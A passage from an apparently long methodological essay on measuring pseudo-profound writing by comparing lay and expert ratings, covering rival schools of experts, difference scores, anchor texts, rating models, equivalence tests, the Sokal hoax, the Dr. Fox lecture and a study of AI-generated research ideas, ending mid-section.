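An expert who gives low marks to everything lowers E for each text he rates. This doesn't affect the ranking if the same experts rate all the texts. If they don't, a statistical adjustment can estimate each expert's severity and remove it. Within a field, severity may explain little of the disagreement. Hesselberg and colleagues calculated that removing every reviewer's general strictness or leniency would reduce disagreement by about 1.5%.

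Pier and colleagues, however, found that reviewers didn't agree on how to turn a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a rating. Hamilton (2018) reports in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* that each reviewer was consistent but differed from the others. This looks more like a difference in severity, and clearer descriptions of each point on the scale might help. Severity could also matter more between fields than within them. If all number theorists are harsher than all literary critics, recruiting more number theorists won't correct the gap.

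#### Different sub-specialties

Two experts may disagree because they are in effect rating different parts of the same text. For example, an essay might use Newton's optics to interpret a poem by Keats. A Keats scholar may give it a low rating because its reading of the poem is familiar, while a historian of science gives it a high one because it makes a new point about Newton. Matching experts to the text more closely means finding people who know both subjects, or asking each expert to judge only the part they know and then combining the judgements.

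Closer matching doesn't reliably produce agreement, though. Hesselberg and colleagues found about 15% more disagreement in specialist reviews than in those by general panel members, the opposite of what they expected. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* also found slightly larger differences between the scores of reviewers with more expertise. Specialists may notice more to argue about, or funders may send them the most complicated applications. Close matching is meant to improve judgements, so it should be tested by whether the experts find more planted faults, even if their ratings differ more.

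Experts can also agree because they are all judging the wrong thing. The reviewers studied by Forscher and colleagues agreed most about the quality of the investigator. The researchers suspect this is because reviewers could simply count publications and grants. Experts might also agree closely about an essay's substance if they rated it by counting its references.

#### Rival schools

The other three remedies don't resolve disagreements between rival schools. Adding raters only makes the mean more precise, as with essay A. Adjusting for severity fails because an analytic Marxist may be harsh about Althusser and generous about Cohen. Matching experts more closely to the text fails because both sides may know Althusser's work equally well. So the researcher has to keep the schools' ratings separate.

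Experts may not be able to say what they look for, so asking them to describe their standards may not be a reliable way to identify schools. Lin and colleagues adapted a language model to imitate each of nine experts, using information about the expert's background. Adding the expert's own criteria made the model less accurate for seven of them. The researchers suggest that some expertise is hard to put into words, and that the experts, who described their criteria after making the original ratings, may have been rationalising. It is probably safer to classify experts by whom they studied with, where they publish and whose work they cite, and then check whether their ratings divide them into the same groups.

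### Testing for a shared standard

The ratings themselves can show whether a panel shares one standard. Anthropologists developed cultural consensus analysis to study what members of a group believe when the researcher doesn't know the accepted answers. To apply it to an expert panel, a researcher would do the following:

1. Have every expert rate the same set of texts, preferably at least 20.
2. Calculate the correlation between each pair of experts across those texts.
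3. Look for a single number for each expert, their "competence", such that multiplying any two experts' numbers gives roughly the correlation between them. If everyone follows one standard and makes independent errors, such numbers should exist.
4. Check how much of the remaining pattern a second dimension would explain. A common rule of thumb is that the first dimension should be at least three times as strong as the second, and that nobody should have a negative competence.
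5. If the panel passes, average the ratings, giving more weight to experts with higher competence.

Two panels of six experts can have the same average correlation between experts, 0.3, but different patterns of agreement. In one panel, every pair has a correlation of 0.3. The other consists of two schools of three, with correlations of 0.6 within a school and 0.1 between schools. The strength of each dimension is its eigenvalue, which is calculated from the table of correlations.

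| Panel | Average correlation | First dimension | Second dimension | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One standard | 0.3 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 3.6 |
| Two schools | 0.3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

The panels are equally reliable by average correlation, but only one passes the test. The usual reliability figures for peer review therefore can't show whether reviewers' disagreements are scattered or divide them into camps. A general difference in severity doesn't affect the test, because if one expert rates every text exactly two points lower than another, their ratings still correlate perfectly.

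A panel from a single school passes the test easily, even if its standard is bad. A panel from two schools also passes if they agree about most texts but disagree about a few, so the researcher should compare the schools' mean ratings for each text as well.

Another method, published by the statisticians Dawid and Skene in 1979, combines judgements that sort cases into categories, and they applied it to anaesthetists' assessments of patients. For pseudo-profundity, each expert might classify a text as hollow or sound. The calculation starts from something like a majority vote, then estimates how often each expert errs and gives less weight to those who seem to err more. It repeats this until the results barely change.

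The method assumes that every text has one correct category, that an expert's error rate is the same for all texts in a category, and that experts err independently. Rival schools violate the last assumption, because members of a school are right or wrong together. They may also violate the first. Suppose five experts call a text hollow and three call it sound. If hollow and sound texts are equally common and every expert is right 80% of the time, the odds that the text is hollow are 16 to 1. Now suppose the three belong to a minority school and have been outvoted on other texts too. The method may then estimate that the three are right only 60% of the time and the other five 90%. Although nobody has learned anything new about the text, the odds that it is hollow rise to about 17,000 to 1.

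Dawid and Skene's method is useful when experts are trying to answer the same question and some are better at it than others. A researcher should first check whether the experts belong to different schools of thought, because the method treats members of a minority school as bad raters.

### Average, separate or withhold

When experts disagree about a text, the researcher has three reasonable options: average the ratings anyway, report a gap for each school of experts, or declare the text unscorable.

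Averaging gives every text one number, which makes texts easy to compare, and it is the right policy when the disagreement is random. But for a contested text, the number depends on how many experts from each school are on the panel. With four admirers of Althusser and two analytic Marxists, essay A would have a gap of 0.3. With two admirers and four analytic Marxists, the gap would be 1.7. A researcher could get almost any score between −1 and +3 by choosing whom to invite.

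Reporting a separate gap for each school avoids this problem. If essay A has a gap of −1 among admirers of Althusser and +3 among analytic Marxists, a reader who trusts one of the schools can use that school's gap. When the gaps for all the schools have the same sign, the main conclusion doesn't depend on choosing between them. For example, lay readers rate an essay with gaps of +1 and +3 higher than either school does.

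The policy requires many experts because each school needs its own panel. If ratings within a school have a standard deviation of 1.5, three experts give a margin of error of 3.7 points, which is too wide to be useful, and ten give about 1.1. The policy also requires deciding which groups count as schools. A guru's followers may share standards that everyone else rejects, and they will probably find substance in whatever he writes. They should have to pass the same tests as other experts, including finding planted faults, before their ratings are used to calculate a separate gap for their school. These tests won't settle every case, because a school's members might be good at finding misquotations and invalid inferences but still admire empty prose.

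Declaring a text unscorable is the most cautious policy, and sometimes the only honest one, for instance when there are too few qualified experts to form separate panels. As a general rule for contested texts, it would be too lenient, because an author could avoid a bad score by having a few well-placed defenders. Schools that write a lot of pseudo-profound text would be the most likely to benefit. The rule would also penalise original work, which often divides experts at first.

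It is probably best to average the ratings when the panel appears to share a standard, and to report a separate gap for each school when ratings differ by schools identified in advance. The researcher should withhold the score when the ratings are too few or too scattered to support either approach, and should always publish the individual ratings so that readers can see whether an E of 4 came from six 4s.

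A researcher shouldn't avoid disagreement by recruiting experts from only one school. If every panelist were an Althusserian, for example, they might all give essay A a 6. Bornmann and colleagues quote Liv Langfeldt, who argues that low agreement may show that a panel is highly competent because it represents many views of what makes research valuable.

### Whether experts and lay readers are really two groups

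If experts can divide into schools, expertise may not be the most important division among readers. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) looked for groups among 101 readers of 1,471 short stories and film synopses, some written by people and some by AI. They combined five existing datasets and measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length and variety of topics. For each reader, they trained a model to predict which of two texts the reader would prefer. They then grouped readers by the features that mattered most in those predictions, without using any information about who was an expert.

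The readers fell into two groups that mostly matched their expertise. One group, mainly lay readers, gave more weight to complex sentences, rich vocabulary and readability. The other, mainly critics and professional writers, gave more weight to the range of topics, sentence rhythm and changes in emotional tone. Creative writing students were divided between the two.

This supports separate lay and expert panels, but it also raises a problem for subtracting one panel's ratings from the other's. The defence of subtraction was that lay readers are estimating something experts can judge better. If the two groups value different things, the gap partly measures a difference in taste. Asking specifically about depth and substance should reduce this effect, since the datasets mostly used broader ratings of quality and creativity. Differences in taste are also more legitimate in fiction than in an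 essay meant to make a claim.

The groups may not reflect expertise, though, because each dataset had only one kind of reader. Business students read film synopses of about 80 words and preferred the AI text in 58% of comparisons. One set of critics and writers compared stories from *The New Yorker* with AI versions and preferred the AI text in only 2%. The texts also came from different authors and AI systems, so readers might have formed the same groups because of what they read rather than their expertise.

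A better test would give the same essays to lay readers and to experts from several schools, ask everyone the same questions, and group the raters by their ratings alone. If Althusser's admirers ended up in the same group as the lay readers, and the analytic Marxists in another, the important division would be between schools, and the gap would depend mostly on which school the experts came from. Lay readers might also be split. An L of 5 could come from half the panel giving an essay 7 and the other half 3, so the lay ratings need the same check for camps as the expert ratings.

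## From two sets of ratings to a number that can be compared across fields

Once both panels have rated a text, calculating the gap takes one subtraction, but comparing gaps from different fields is harder. An essay on physics and an essay on poetry may each have a gap of 1, but the physicists may mark more harshly than the critics, or use only the middle of the scale. The panels may also understand the same question differently. Physicists might take "not trivial" to mean that a claim is new to physicists, while critics take it to mean that the claim is worth making.

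Two studies of student writing show how much fields can differ. *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2008) reports how ten published poets and 106 students rated the creativity of science-fiction haiku that other students had written in about ten minutes. *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and Cole, 2009) repeats the comparison with short stories and ten writers as the experts. Both studies apparently used the same student writers and the same lay raters.

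| | Poems | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Lay mean | 4.47 | 4.79 |
| Expert mean | 3.09 | 4.50 |
| Average gap | 1.38 | 0.29 |
| Standard deviation, lay | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Standard deviation, experts | 0.90 | 1.85 |
| Correlation between lay and expert ratings | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Reliability, lay | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Reliability, experts | 0.83 | 0.92 |

The average gap, calculated here from the means, was almost five times as large for poems as for stories. Kaufman and colleagues think the poets who rated them probably had higher standards because they usually read much better poems, so the larger gap doesn't show that the poems were more pseudo-profound. A gap of 1.38 is therefore ordinary for a poem, but for a story it means that lay readers were unusually impressed compared with experts.

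These numbers are best read with some caution because the raters judged creativity instead of depth and substance. The poetry study also lists a lay average of 6.88 for one poem on a scale that ended at 6, so at least one of its published figures must be wrong.

### How reliable a difference is

The reliability of a set of ratings is the share of its variation that comes from real differences between the texts. Suppose both panels' ratings have a variance of 1, with reliabilities R(L) and R(E) and a correlation of r. The variance of the gap is then 2 − 2r. The part that comes from real differences is R(L) + R(E) − 2r, because the two panels' errors are independent and don't contribute to the correlation. Dividing the second by the first gives

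reliability of G = (mean of R(L) and R(E) − r) ÷ (1 − r)

If both panels have a reliability of 0.8 and their ratings correlate at 0.6, the reliability of the gap is (0.8 − 0.6) ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 0.5. Half of the variation in the gap is error, even though each panel is fairly reliable, because subtraction removes what the panels agree about but keeps the errors of both. If new panels rated a text whose gap was 2 points above average, we would expect the new gap to be only 1 point above average.

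With the same two panels, the gap would have a reliability of 0.75 if lay and expert ratings correlated at 0.2, and 0.33 if they correlated at 0.7. So the gap gets noisier as the two sets of ratings agree more closely. In a field where lay readers judge almost as well as experts, there is little real difference to find, and a ranking of texts by their gaps would mostly reflect chance.

A low correlation makes a difference much more reliable, as a Swedish study shows. Erlandsson, Nilsson and colleagues (2018), in *Bullshit-sensitivity predicts prosocial behavior*, asked 1,015 people how meaningful they found seven pseudo-profound sentences and seven genuinely profound ones. The reliabilities were 0.82 and 0.89, and the correlation was 0.21. If the two sets of scores varied about equally, the reliability of bullshit sensitivity, the difference between them, was

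(0.855 − 0.21) ÷ (1 − 0.21) ≈ 0.82

But this score ranks people, not texts, so the 0.82 gives no indication of how consistently two panels would rank essays by their gaps.

Larger panels would make the gap more reliable. Suppose lay and expert ratings would correlate at 0.75 if neither panel made errors. If each panel has a reliability of 0.8, the observed correlation falls to 0.6 and the gap has a reliability of 0.5, as above. The gap's reliability rises to 0.69 if both panels reach 0.9, and to 0.83 if they reach 0.95. Getting from 0.8 to 0.95 takes almost five times as many raters. The lay panel usually needs more people than the expert panel. Kaufman and colleagues calculated that ten students would have a reliability of only 0.53 when rating stories, compared with 0.92 for the ten experts.

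#### When one panel's ratings vary more

The formula has a more general version for panels whose ratings vary by different amounts. With the standard deviations in the table, it gives the gap a reliability of about 0.85 for both poems and stories. Despite that reliability, the gap for stories was almost the expert rating with its sign reversed (r = −0.93), because the experts' ratings varied about two and a half times as much as the students' did. Stories that impressed the students more even tended to have smaller gaps (r = −0.41), which is undesirable in a measure of pseudo-profundity.

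Dividing each panel's ratings by their standard deviation before subtracting gives the panels equal influence on the gap. For the stories, this lowers the gap's reliability to 0.74, but the gap then depends on both panels. The method assumes that a panel whose ratings vary less is rating more cautiously. That may be wrong, because the panel may have good reason to think the texts are similar. Its average ratings may also cluster near the middle because its members disagree, even if each of them uses the whole scale.

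### The case against difference scores

Psychologists have argued about difference scores for decades, mostly because researchers used them to measure how much people improve between two tests. Cronbach and Furby (1970), in *How We Should Measure "Change"*, conclude that such scores are rarely useful, and extend the argument to other differences between two variables. One of their objections applies to the gap because subtracting E from L gives both ratings equal weight, and there is little reason to assume in advance that this is right. L − 0.5E, for example, might identify hollow texts better. They recommend using data to find the best combination, or analysing the two variables separately.

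A difference also can't contain information that its two parts lack (Edwards, 1994, *Regression Analysis as an Alternative to Difference Scores*), and it can hide which part is responsible for a result. *Ten Difference Score Myths* (Edwards, 2001) gives an example from research on jobs. Several studies had found that people were more satisfied when their jobs compared well with their expectations. When later studies analysed experiences and expectations separately, satisfaction depended on the experiences, whatever people had expected. Similarly, if readers shared texts with large gaps more often, the reason might just be that they share texts that seem deep, whether or not experts found any substance in them.

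Asking experts directly how overrated a text is wouldn't solve the problem. Edwards reanalysed a study in which people rated 13 features of their jobs by how much they had, how much they wanted, and how far apart the two were. Only 5 of the 13 features showed the pattern expected if people had subtracted one amount from the other. For the median feature, the ratings of the two amounts explained just 28% of the variation in the rated gap. Experts would also have to guess how lay readers react, while the lay panel can report its own reactions.

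Marketing researchers have already used a gap score on a large scale in SERVQUAL, an index of service quality. Customers answer 22 pairs of questions about the service they expect and the service they perceive they get, and the score is the difference. Fogarty, Catts and Forlin, in *Measuring service quality*, describe two criticisms of the index, that there was little evidence the gap predicted what it was supposed to and that it could be unreliable if nearly all customers had very high expectations. The gap between L and E would have the second weakness in a set of respected essays if experts gave nearly all of them top marks for substance, because differences in the gap would then come almost entirely from lay readers' ratings.

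SERVQUAL also has defenders. *A Reassessment of the Reliability of Difference Scores* reports reasonably good reliability for scores of this type, and Zimmerman argues that the usual case against simple gain scores relies on unrealistic assumptions. Elliott compared SERVQUAL with a version that measures only perceptions, and suggests that SERVQUAL may be better at helping managers diagnose problems.

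The same comparison would be a good test of the gap. Researchers could mix sound texts, obviously bad texts, and hollow texts known to impress people, then check whether the gap identifies the last group better than L or E alone. If E did equally well, there would be no need to pay for a lay panel.

### Anchor texts

None of this makes a gap in physics comparable with one in poetry. For that, researchers need something to compare the panels against. Exam boards have a similar problem with different versions of a test, and solve it by putting some of the same questions in each. Kaufman and colleagues note that including the same items in separately judged groups allows limited comparisons between the groups. But physicists and literary critics can't share anchor texts, because neither group is expert in the other's subject. Each field needs its own, which a researcher could make like this:

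1. Choose several short passages that experts in the field respect.
2. Make a hollow version of each by replacing its claims with empty phrases, while keeping the length, technical terms and tone. Ask experts who aren't on the panel to confirm that no substance remains.
3. Make another version by scrambling the words.
4. Mix the anchors with the other texts, without labels, and make sure nobody reads two versions of the same passage.
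5. Rescale each panel's ratings so that its average for the scrambled versions becomes 0 and its average for the respected passages becomes 100.

In this invented example, the original ratings run from −3 to +3, and each anchor rating is an average over several texts.

| | Physics, lay | Physics, experts | Poetry, lay | Poetry, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respected passages | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
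| Hollow versions | 0.7 | −2.5 | 1.6 | −2.2 |
| Scrambled versions | −2 | −3 | −2 | −3 |
| New essay | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| New essay, rescaled | 83 | 50 | 75 | 75 |

Both essays have a raw gap of 1, but the rescaled gap is 33 for the physics essay and 0 for the poetry essay. The poetry essay scores 0 because both panels place it at the same point between scrambled and respected text. Respected writing on poetry gets the same raw gap from these panels. The hollow versions have rescaled gaps of 80 in physics and 70 in poetry, which is roughly what a badly pseudo-profound text would score in each field.

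Errors in the anchor ratings affect every score. If the lay panel had given the respected physics passages 1.5 instead of 1, the physics essay's rescaled gap would be 21, so each field needs several anchors of each kind. The method also assumes that a one-point difference in each panel's ratings means as much near the bottom of the scale as near the top.

The rescaling's biggest assumption is that the respected passages in both fields are equally deep and equally substantial. Scrambled text is probably about equally empty in every field, but nobody has a scale for comparing a good page about quantum mechanics with a good page about Keats. Suppose the respected poetry passages had only half as much substance as the physics ones, though they looked just as deep. The critics' rating of the new essay should then be about 38 instead of 75, and its gap would be 38, slightly larger than the physics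 essay's. A field whose most admired writing is hollow would therefore look sound, because the rescaling would treat that writing as the standard. Choosing passages that rival schools all respect reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

### Subtracting the field's usual gap

It takes less work to collect a sample of texts from each field, calculate their average gap, and subtract it from the gap of each new text. With the students' writing as the baseline, a poem with a gap of 1.38 would score 0, and a story with the same gap would score 1.09. The subtraction removes any severity that affects all the texts in a field equally.

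The amount to subtract has to come from each field, because the gap between lay and expert ratings varies from field to field. Students' ratings followed the experts' much more closely for stories than for poems. Kaufman and colleagues suggest this may be because more people read fiction. In *Furious Activity vs. Understanding*, Baer, Cropley and Reiter-Palmon (2013) studied "quasi-experts", who have more experience than novices but no recognised standing as experts. These raters seemed suitable for short stories, but the results were mixed when engineering quasi-experts rated a mousetrap design.

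Subtracting each field's average assumes that all fields are equally pseudo-profound on average. With the adjusted scores, we can identify an essay that is unusual for literary criticism, but we can't tell whether literary criticism has more pseudo-profound essays than physics, because the subtraction removes any such difference. The average also depends on which works are sampled, so haiku that students wrote in ten minutes would be a poor baseline for the work of professional poets.

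Telling panelists how to distribute their ratings has a similar effect. Panelists in the poetry study had instructions to put roughly equal numbers of poems at each of the six levels. If everyone had complied, both panels would have averaged about 3.5 and the average gap would have been close to 0. The students' average of 4.47 suggests that many of them didn't.

### Statistical models of severity

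Many-facet Rasch models, which testing organisations use to adjust for strict and lenient examiners, estimate each rater's severity along with the quality of each text. In the simplest version, the probability that a rater chooses a rating k instead of the next one down, k − 1, follows from

ln(P(k) ÷ P(k − 1)) = B − C − F(k)

Here B is the quality of the text, C is the rater's severity, and F(k) is how hard it is to get from a rating of k − 1 to k. If B is 1 and F(k) is 0, a rater with a severity of 0.5 who is deciding between k − 1 and k will choose k about 62% of the time, and one with a severity of −0.5 will choose it about 82% of the time. A program finds the values that best fit all the ratings. L and E need separate models because the panels answer different questions.

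Raters can rate different texts, as long as the texts overlap enough to link all the raters, directly or through others. If Anna and Ben have texts in common, and so do Ben and Clara, the model can compare Anna with Clara. Physicists and critics usually have no such link. Adding 1 to the quality of every physics essay and 1 to the severity of every physicist would then leave the model's predictions unchanged, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the physicists are harsh or the essays are bad.

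Lay ratings are easier to link across fields, because people with no training in either subject can rate essays on both. The impressiveness ratings can then share one scale. To link the substance ratings, researchers would need either enough people who are expert in both fields or anchor texts, which would require the same assumption as before.

A basic Rasch model also assumes that all raters respond equally strongly to quality. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use the more flexible graded response model to study language models that rate texts and images. This model estimates how strongly ratings respond to quality and how good something has to be to get each rating, which helps when one judge uses all five points of a scale and another uses only the top three. But their version starts by assuming that quality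 averages 0. Fitting it separately to physics and poetry would therefore put the average text in each field at about the same point, much like subtracting each field's usual gap.

### Anchoring vignettes

Survey researchers have another method for people who use a scale differently. They ask everyone to rate the same short descriptions of imaginary cases, called anchoring vignettes, as well as the real case. Expert panelists could rate the substance of two imaginary essays:

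- Essay A repeats a familiar point in difficult language.
- Essay B makes one new point and supports it with a good argument.

Suppose a physicist rates A −2 and B 1, while a critic rates A −3 and B −1. Each then rates a real essay in their own field 0. The critic's 0 is more favorable because it puts the essay above B, while the physicist's 0 puts the essay between A and B.

Unlike anchor texts, vignettes can be identical in every field. They work only if panelists apply the same standards to a one-line description as to a real essay, and if the description means the same to everyone. The second condition is doubtful here, because a "new point" might be a result nobody has derived before in physics but a new way of reading one line in criticism. Vignettes would probably correct for general harshness better than for such differences in meaning. They suit the expert panel better than the lay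 panel, because a description of a deep-sounding essay doesn't itself sound deep.

### Removing the part of L that E predicts

Instead of subtracting E, a researcher can calculate how deep a text with that much substance usually seems in its field, and subtract that. What remains is the residual, the part of L that E doesn't predict:

predicted L = mean L + r × (SD of L ÷ SD of E) × (E − mean E)

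residual = L − predicted L

Suppose a poem and a story each get 5.5 from lay readers and 2 from experts, so both have a raw gap of 3.5. Based on the figures for the students' writing, the predicted lay ratings are 4.24 for the poem and 4.09 for the story, which leaves residuals of about 1.3 and 1.4. Residuals vary much less for stories, where lay readers follow the experts more closely, so the poem is about 1.5 standard deviations above its predicted rating and the story is about 2.7 above. A 3.5-point gap at this expert rating would therefore be rare among the student stories but fairly common among the poems.

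The residual doesn't require a fixed weight for E, and a panel's general severity doesn't affect it. But it measures how unusual a text is rather than how pseudo-profound it is. If hollow texts in a field usually impress lay readers, the prediction already accounts for this, and a typical hollow text gets a residual near 0. Cronbach and Furby make the same point about improvement between tests, where the residual identifies people who improved more than expected but discards some real improvement.

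The residual also works worst when lay readers can't recognise substance. If L and E are uncorrelated, E doesn't help predict L, and the residual is just L minus its average. For the students' poems, the residual would correlate with L at 0.98, so sound poems that impressed lay readers would score nearly as high as hollow ones.

### Reporting both ratings

The other alternative is to publish L and E as a pair. An essay with an L of 3 and an E of 2 has the same gap as one with an L of −1 and an E of −2, but the first is a good essay that lay readers slightly overrate, while both panels rate the second poorly. The pair also shows which panel's ratings caused a change in the gap, such as the increases that irrelevant brain talk produced in the 2008 neuroscience experiment.

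Erlandsson and colleagues chose this approach for most of their analysis because of the known problems with difference scores. The correlations they report show what it adds:

| | Gave to charity in the past year | Volunteered to answer more questions for charity |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of profound sentences | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Ratings of pseudo-profound sentences | −0.05 | −0.21 |
| Difference (sensitivity) | 0.20 | 0.36 |

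For past donations, the difference did no better than the ratings of profound sentences alone. For volunteering, both sets of ratings mattered, and the difference did better than either. Someone who saw only the last row couldn't tell these two cases apart.

L and E as a pair don't rank texts, though, and anyone who wants a ranking will probably subtract one from the other anyway. So it makes sense to publish both with their margins of error, along with the rescaled gap for comparing texts within a field. For comparisons between fields, the anchors' own ratings should appear beside the scores, so that readers can judge whether the respected passages are equally good.

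## What a gap of zero means

A gap of zero means that lay readers and experts rate a text as equally deep. This can happen in at least six ways, most of which don't show that the text is good. Sound writing can also have a nonzero gap. In the 2008 neuroscience experiment, the good, plain explanations had a positive gap.

| Why the gap is zero | L | E | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text is sound and everyone recognises it | High | High | Test whether the experts' ratings depend on its content |
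| The text is openly empty | Low | Low | Look at both ratings |
| Opposite errors cancel out | Any | Any | Look at individual ratings and individual texts |
| Lay readers copy expert opinion | Close to E | Any | Use readers who don't know what experts think |
| The text fools both panels | High | High | Test whether the experts' ratings depend on its content |
| The panels are too small | Uncertain | Uncertain | Run an equivalence test |

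A sound text and a text that fools everyone can have identical ratings, so no calculation on L and E will separate them.

### Empty texts, cancelling errors and copied opinions

When both ratings are low, a gap of zero is usually the right score, as it is for scrambled words or plain truths about babies. The exception is original or very technical work that neither panel can follow. Experts should therefore say whether they understood a text and found nothing in it, or didn't understand it. If most didn't understand it, experts who work closer to its subject should rate it.

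Errors can cancel out within one text or across several. A divided lay panel may have an average that matches E even though no reader agreed with the experts. A journal with five essays at +2 and five at −2 also has an average gap of zero. A researcher can detect cancellation across texts by averaging the sizes of the gaps without their signs, which gives 2 for this journal. Random error alone would also give an average size above zero, but only about 0.4 if each gap had a standard error of 0.5.

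Lay readers may also know what experts think, for instance because they studied a famous poem at school. Let L₀ be the rating they would give on their own, and *w* the weight they give to expert opinion, from 0 to 1. Then

L = (1 − w)L₀ + wE

G = (1 − w)(L₀ − E)

When lay readers copy expert opinion, the gap between their ratings and the experts' shrinks towards zero. If they give expert opinion a weight of 0.75, a gap of 4 becomes a gap of 1. Removing the author's name and excluding readers who recognise the text should prevent most of this copying. To measure what remains, a researcher could tell a separate lay panel that specialists admire the text and see how much its ratings change.

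### When the panels are too small

A study with few raters will often find no significant difference between L and E, whatever the true gap is. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, warns that researchers often take such a result as evidence that there is no effect. He recommends a procedure called two one-sided tests, which would work as follows for the gap:

1. Before collecting any ratings, state the smallest gap that would matter. This is the margin. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* uses −0.5 to 0.5 as an example, but suppose here that it is −1 to 1.
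2. Test whether the ratings rule out a gap of 1 or more.
3. Test separately whether they rule out a gap of −1 or less.
4. If they rule out both, conclude that the gap is too small to matter.

An ordinary test starts by assuming that there is no gap. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* explains that an equivalence test instead starts by assuming that the gap is larger than the margin, and the data have to be strong enough to reject that assumption. With the usual 5% threshold for each test, a text passes if the 90% confidence interval for its gap lies entirely inside the margin.

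Suppose lay ratings have a standard deviation of 1.8 and expert ratings 1.5, as in earlier examples, and a text has a gap of 0.1. With 76 lay readers and 12 experts, the 90% interval runs from about −0.7 to 0.9, so the text passes. With only 5 experts, it runs from about −1.3 to 1.5, which is too wide to show whether the text is fairly rated or moderately pseudo-profound. An ordinary test would find no significant difference in either case.

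The result from the 12 experts was also lucky, because even if the true gap were exactly zero, a study of that size would pass the text only about a quarter of the time. The estimate has to fall very close to zero for the text to pass. To pass it 80% of the time, a researcher would need about 48 people in each panel, or about 190 if the margin were half a point. Few fields could supply that many experts for one essay, so researchers will have to report many gaps of zero as unresolved.

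The margin needs to be justified, because almost any text would pass if it were wide enough. Anchor texts could provide a scale. For example, if the hollow anchors in a field have gaps of about 3, a margin of 1 is a third of the gap expected for a badly pseudo-profound text. An equivalence test accounts only for random error, though, so if a text fools both panels, larger panels will make the researcher more confident in the wrong answer.

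### When a text fools both panels

No experts were asked to rate the substance of nonsense in their own subject in either of the two famous deceptions that people often cite as proof that experts fall for it.

#### The Sokal hoax

In 1996 the physicist Alan Sokal published an article on the "hermeneutics of quantum gravity" in *Social Text*, a journal of cultural studies, then revealed that it was a parody. One passage compares liberal feminists who settle for being "pro-choice" with liberal mathematicians who settle for the axiom of choice. The axiom is the principle that, for any collection of non-empty sets with no members in common, there is a set containing exactly one member of each, which has nothing to do with abortion. In a letter in Lingua Franca's *Mystery Science Theater* (1996), the philosophers Paul Boghossian and Thomas Nagel call such errors elementary blunders.

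The editors of *Social Text* didn't ask a physicist to review Sokal's article. According to Discover's *I Refute It Thus*, they argued that theirs was not a scientific journal, so they could reasonably assume that an established physicist had his physics right. Sokal argues in *A Physicist Experiments With Cultural Studies* that they should have consulted a scientist because they couldn't judge the technical parts. He was more surprised that they missed the article's general illogic. Andrew Ross, one of the editors, wrote in Times Higher Education that they had accepted it with considerable hesitation, as the work of a progressive physicist, and expected readers to find its views offbeat.

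The editors were deciding whether to print the article, and the author's profession was part of its appeal, so their acceptance is weak evidence of what E would have been. A blind panel would not have known the author's profession, and a physicist on the panel would have caught the errors.

A reader can also fail to spot a hoax without admiring it. The sociologist Steve Fuller, who had an article in the same issue, admits in his letter to Lingua Franca that he didn't see through Sokal's article at first, but he wasn't impressed by it. He thought Sokal had fallen back on postmodern jargon because he didn't know the history of his own field, so Fuller might well have given the article a low rating while believing it was sincere.

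Sokal's article is hollow because of its contents, which Boghossian and Nagel say anyone familiar with the subject could have checked. His insincerity doesn't make it hollow, because arguments can be good even if their author doesn't believe them, as the physicist Steven Weinberg points out in *Sokal's Hoax*.

Sokal's hoax showed that the editors of one journal would print an article full of errors that a specialist could have found. Physics World's *Reality is not a hoax* concludes that the article's publication proves nothing profound in itself, and Sokal later said much the same. To find out whether experts in cultural studies can recognise substance, a researcher would need to show many of them both sound and hollow articles, with the authors' names removed, and compare their ratings of the two kinds.

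#### The Dr. Fox lecture

In 1973 Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly published a study of a lecture with almost no content. According to Knight, in *The Dr. Fox Effect*, they expected that an impressive enough lecture could leave experienced students satisfied that they had learned something, even if its content was meaningless. They hired an actor to speak as Dr. Myron L. Fox on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education". *Significance* reports that his invented biography made him a pupil of John von Neumann, one of the founders of game theory.

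Armstrong (1980) describes a one-hour lecture of double talk, false logic and contradictory statements, followed by half an hour of discussion. Its three audiences, which *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture* puts at 11, 11 and 33 people, included psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and educators. They found the lecture clear and stimulating, and none of them realised that it was nonsense.

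These people had impressive credentials, but not in game theory, so for this lecture they were a lay panel. If a researcher had mistaken them for experts and compared their ratings with the general public's, both panels would probably have been impressed and the gap would have been close to zero. The remedy is to recruit game theorists. The study doesn't show whether the lecture would have fooled them too, though that seems unlikely.

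It also doesn't show that the audience thought they had understood, because, as Walker points out, nobody asked them. The questionnaire asked whether the lecture had stimulated their thinking, and over 90% said yes, but even a lecture that made no sense could do that. Peer and Babad, in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, repeated the study with the original video and rejected the idea that the lecture had seduced people into believing they had learned something.

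In a later experiment, 207 students watched lectures that varied in content and delivery. According to Discover, their ratings reflected the amount of content only when the delivery was dull. The model above treats *a*, which measures how strongly lay ratings follow substance, as fixed. This result suggests that *a* may fall as a text or lecture becomes more attractive, which is when it matters most that lay ratings follow substance. But students who saw the lively lectures also did better on a test of the material, so they weren't wrong to value the delivery.

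#### Research ideas before and after someone tried them

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) provides better evidence about real experts. In an earlier study, reviewers who specialised in language technology rated research ideas from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, higher than ideas from other specialists. Si and colleagues then had people carry out the ideas to see whether the ratings would hold up.

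Forty-three researchers each got a randomly assigned idea on a topic they knew. Nineteen got an idea from a human and 24 got one from an AI system, and none of them knew which kind they had. They spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. Then 58 expert reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas had come from, rated the finished projects. All ratings in the table run from 1 to 10.

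| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
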